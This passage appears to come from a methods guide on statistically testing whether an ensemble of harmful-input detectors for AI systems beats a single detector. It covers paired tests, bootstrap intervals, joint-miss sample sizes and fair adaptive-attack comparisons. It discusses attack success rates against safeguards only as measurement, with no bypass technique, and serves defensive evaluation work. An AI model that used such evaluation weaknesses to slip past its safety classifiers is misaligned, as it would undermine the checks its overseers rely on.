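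The test also has an exact version, which adds up binomial probabilities and gives p = 0.013 here. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which gives 0.010. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated each version's false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it is needlessly strict and misses real differences. The simple z version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, and Fagerland and colleagues recommend it for any sample size. The choice matters most when there are few disagreements. For a split of 7 to 1, the exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p version gives 0.039.

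If the true rates are like those in the example, a test needs about 1,200 harmful inputs to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

Those inputs also have to be independent, which several wordings of one request are not. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared their aggregator with the unprotected model, 43 attempts succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 succeeded only with it, which gives an exact p-value of 0.0003. But the attempts came from 100 requests, each used three times, so this p-value is probably too small.

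### Uncertainty in the threshold

McNemar's test treats the two thresholds as fixed. It can show that two systems differ at those thresholds, but their true false-alarm rates may also differ. A threshold that flags exactly 1% of 10,000 harmless inputs could have a true rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

In the earlier model with normally distributed scores, a detector that catches 80% at a 1% false-alarm rate gains about one point of detection for every extra 0.1 points of false alarms. Estimating the threshold from 10,000 harmless inputs therefore adds a standard error of about one point to the detection rate, nearly as much as the 1.3 points from testing on 1,000 harmful inputs.

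The paired bootstrap includes both sources of uncertainty. It imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the old one:

1. Draw 1,000 harmful inputs at random from the 1,000 in the test set, allowing repeats. Do the same for the harmless inputs. Each drawn input keeps its scores from both systems.
2. On the drawn harmless inputs, find each system's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate again.
3. Apply these thresholds to the drawn harmful inputs and record the difference between the detection rates.
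4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the gain.

If the whole interval is above zero, the test supports an improvement at that false-alarm rate. Wu, Martin and Kacker recommend 2,000 repetitions because the estimated standard error then varies by less than 2% between runs of the procedure. They also draw the same inputs for both systems, because ignoring the correlation between the systems' results makes real differences harder to detect.

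In the example, the gain of 2.5 points has a standard error of 1.0 if the thresholds are treated as fixed. Under the normal model with 10,000 harmless inputs, including the uncertainty in the thresholds raises the standard error to 1.7 if the two systems' false alarms are unrelated, and the gain is no longer significant. If the false alarms have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is about 1.2 and the gain is barely significant. With 100,000 harmless inputs, the standard error would be at most 1.1. If a team's McNemar result is significant but its bootstrap interval includes zero, the team may need more harmless inputs, which are usually easier to collect than harmful ones.

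The bootstrap fails when misses are very rare. If a system misses none of 500 harmful inputs, it also misses none in any resample, so the interval for its miss rate contains only zero. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) found that bootstrap intervals for the false-rejection rate contain the true value too rarely when that rate is close to its limit. Wilson intervals, which use a formula instead of resampling, were reliable throughout when they accounted for dependence in the data.

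Step 1 should also keep related inputs together. If the test set has ten wordings of each of 100 requests, it should draw whole requests. With a correlation of 0.5 between results on wordings of the same request, the 1,000 inputs provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. *Beyond ROC-AUC* likewise calls resampling by person the more conservative choice, since each person appears in many comparisons.

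### Testing dependence between members

A dependence test can help explain why an ensemble does or doesn't improve on a single detector, but it cannot show that the ensemble is better. The team should measure φ separately for misses on harmful inputs and false alarms on harmless ones, and compute an interval by resampling inputs. That interval accounts for variation in new inputs from the same source, but not for a different choice of members. Kohli makes the same reservation about the nine judges.

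A small φ can still mean complete overlap. If one detector misses 1% of harmful inputs and another misses 10%, φ cannot exceed 0.30, and it reaches that value when the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one misses.

A permutation test can check whether members share more misses than the difficulty of the inputs explains:

1. Sort the harmful inputs into groups of similar difficulty, or strata, using information that does not come from the detectors under test.
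2. Within each stratum, shuffle one detector's hits and misses among the inputs. Its miss rate in the stratum stays the same, but any link to the other detector's misses on particular inputs disappears.
3. Calculate φ over all strata and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.

The p-value is the share of shuffles with a φ at least as high as the observed one. In Kohli's version, which uses strata based on human disagreement, no shuffle reached the observed value.

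Members that pass this test can still be dependent overall. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, they can miss the same inputs more often than independence predicts just because some inputs are harder for all of them. These joint misses raise the ensemble's miss rate whatever their cause.

A non-significant φ does not show independence either. If two detectors each miss 1% of harmful inputs and are independent, they will both miss the same input an average of 0.1 times per 1,000, so a test on 1,000 harmful inputs will probably find no joint miss. With a true φ of 0.1, joint misses would be 11 times as frequent, yet a third of such tests would still find none. Zero joint misses in 1,000 inputs are compatible with a φ of up to about 0.29. A team that wants to claim near-independence should name the highest φ it could accept and show that the whole confidence interval for φ lies below it.

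### Estimating competence

The competence condition can be checked on labelled inputs that the members did not train on. For each input, Theisen and colleagues calculate the share of members that are wrong, then compare how often narrow majorities are right and wrong. Take seven detectors and 1,000 harmful inputs:

| Detectors that miss | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
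| Inputs | 600 | 150 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

Competence requires four comparisons, starting with the closest votes and then widening the range: 60 inputs against 50, 150 against 80, 300 against 95, and 900 against 100. The sample passes all four.

However, the closest votes are weak evidence about future inputs. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 in this direction could easily occur by chance (one-sided p of about 0.17). If the true proportions match the observed ones, it would take about 3,000 harmful inputs for such a result to become significant. Because competence requires all four comparisons to hold, each has to pass its own test.

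Competence guarantees only that the vote does no worse than the average member, which can be tested directly on the same data. The vote misses 10% of these inputs and the average member misses 14.1%. An input-by-input comparison puts the gain at 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 5.2. The gain over the average member is therefore well established, even though competence is not. The same comparison is also needed on harmless inputs, because a vote that misses less may also raise more false alarms.

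### How many inputs a joint miss rate takes

Two detectors that each miss 1% of harmful inputs would jointly miss one in 10,000 if they were independent. To show that directly, a team has to test enough inputs to rule out a higher rate. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n independent inputs is (1−q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}.$$

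For q = 1/10,000, n is about 30,000. This follows from the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is 3/n. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, so the team needs about 46,000 inputs.

A pair whose true joint miss rate is exactly the claimed one in 10,000 will usually fail this test, because the chance of no joint miss in 30,000 inputs is only 5%. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about one in 134,000. A larger test can allow some joint misses, but it would still need nearly 200,000 harmful inputs to give a pair with a true rate of one in 20,000 an 80% chance of passing.

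Running the second detector only on the harmful inputs that the first one misses saves computation but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. To show with 95% confidence that the second detector misses at most 1% of these inputs, we have to test it on 299 of them and see it catch every one. The first detector misses one harmful input in 100, so finding 299 misses takes about 30,000 harmful inputs.

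Measuring the two miss rates separately takes much less data than measuring the joint miss rate. With 3,000 harmful inputs and 30 misses, a detector's miss rate is between about 0.7% and 1.4%. Multiplying two miss rates of 1% gives a joint miss rate of one in 10,000, but this is correct only if the detectors' misses are independent. A correlation (φ) of only 0.01 between the misses would double the joint rate to two in 10,000, and a sample of 3,000 is only large enough to estimate φ to within about 0.04.

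The result also depends on how the team finds and labels its harmful inputs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the team creates 30,000 inputs by varying a few hundred requests, it has fewer than 30,000 independent inputs.

### Testing on new kinds of input

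To test whether a gain carries over to other kinds of input, such as other languages or longer documents, the team freezes the members, weights and thresholds, then measures both error rates on new collections. False-alarm rates are likely to change, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found that thresholds set to flag 1% of one harmless collection did not keep that rate on others. The team therefore has to reset the ensemble and the single detector to the same false-alarm rate before comparing their detection rates.

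For a claim about new distributions in general, the sample size is the number of collections, however many inputs each one has. If there were no real difference, the ensemble would still beat the single detector on all of five unrelated collections with a probability of 1 in 32.

### Testing under attack

Tests against an attacker are harder to make fair. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about the relative safety of AI systems rest on attack success rates that cannot meaningfully be compared. For example, the attackers may have had different numbers of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts succeeds at least once 64% of the time. Against a weaker system with a 3% chance per attempt, an attacker with only 20 attempts does so 46% of the time, so the weaker system looks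 safer.

A fair test compares attacks on two complete systems, the assembled ensemble and the best single detector, both set to the same false-alarm rate. The attackers should have the same goals, knowledge of the defence, number of attempts and amount of compute, and should adapt to each system separately. The attacks should also start from the same point. In the seven-safeguard study, attacks on a safeguard continued from the results of the attack on the unprotected model, so they used more search in total than the attack they were compared with. Attacking each member separately and combining the results is not a substitute for attacking the assembled ensemble.

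The team should repeat every attack from fresh random starts, because one run may succeed or fail by luck. Grading also adds noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated grader gave different verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded in 4.7% of the pairs of repeated judgments on identical material. Graders should not know which system produced a response. The analysis should compare the two systems on each request, and the bootstrap should keep all runs of a request together.

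Apart from sampling and grading error, the attackers' measured success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve on the same requests. If an input found while attacking one system also gets past the other, it counts as a successful attack on both. A low success rate is weak evidence of protection if the same attackers also fail against an unprotected model.

The success rate measured in an attack test is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, so the difference between two measured rates is not a lower bound on the improvement. If attackers succeed on 30% of requests against the single detector and 20% against the ensemble, a better attacker might reach 40% against the detector and 60% against the ensemble. The test shows an improvement only against the attackers who took part. A claim about every attack within some limit needs a certificate, such as a certified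 radius.

### Evidence for each claim

| Claim: the ensemble is better than … | Evidence it needs | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| the average member | An input-by-input comparison of the vote with the members' mean error on fresh labelled data, for misses and false alarms separately | A high disagreement rate, or competence in a small sample |
| the best member | A member chosen on separate data, or comparisons with all members; a paired bootstrap interval above zero at a fixed false-alarm rate; a stated running cost | A gain over the average member, a higher AUROC, or a φ near zero |
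| the best member under shift | Both error rates on several new collections with everything frozen, then detection at equal false-alarm rates | Error rates or φ from the original collection |
| the best member under attack | Repeated adaptive attacks of equal effort on the assembled ensemble and the best single detector, at equal false-alarm rates | Static attacks, or separate breach rates multiplied together |
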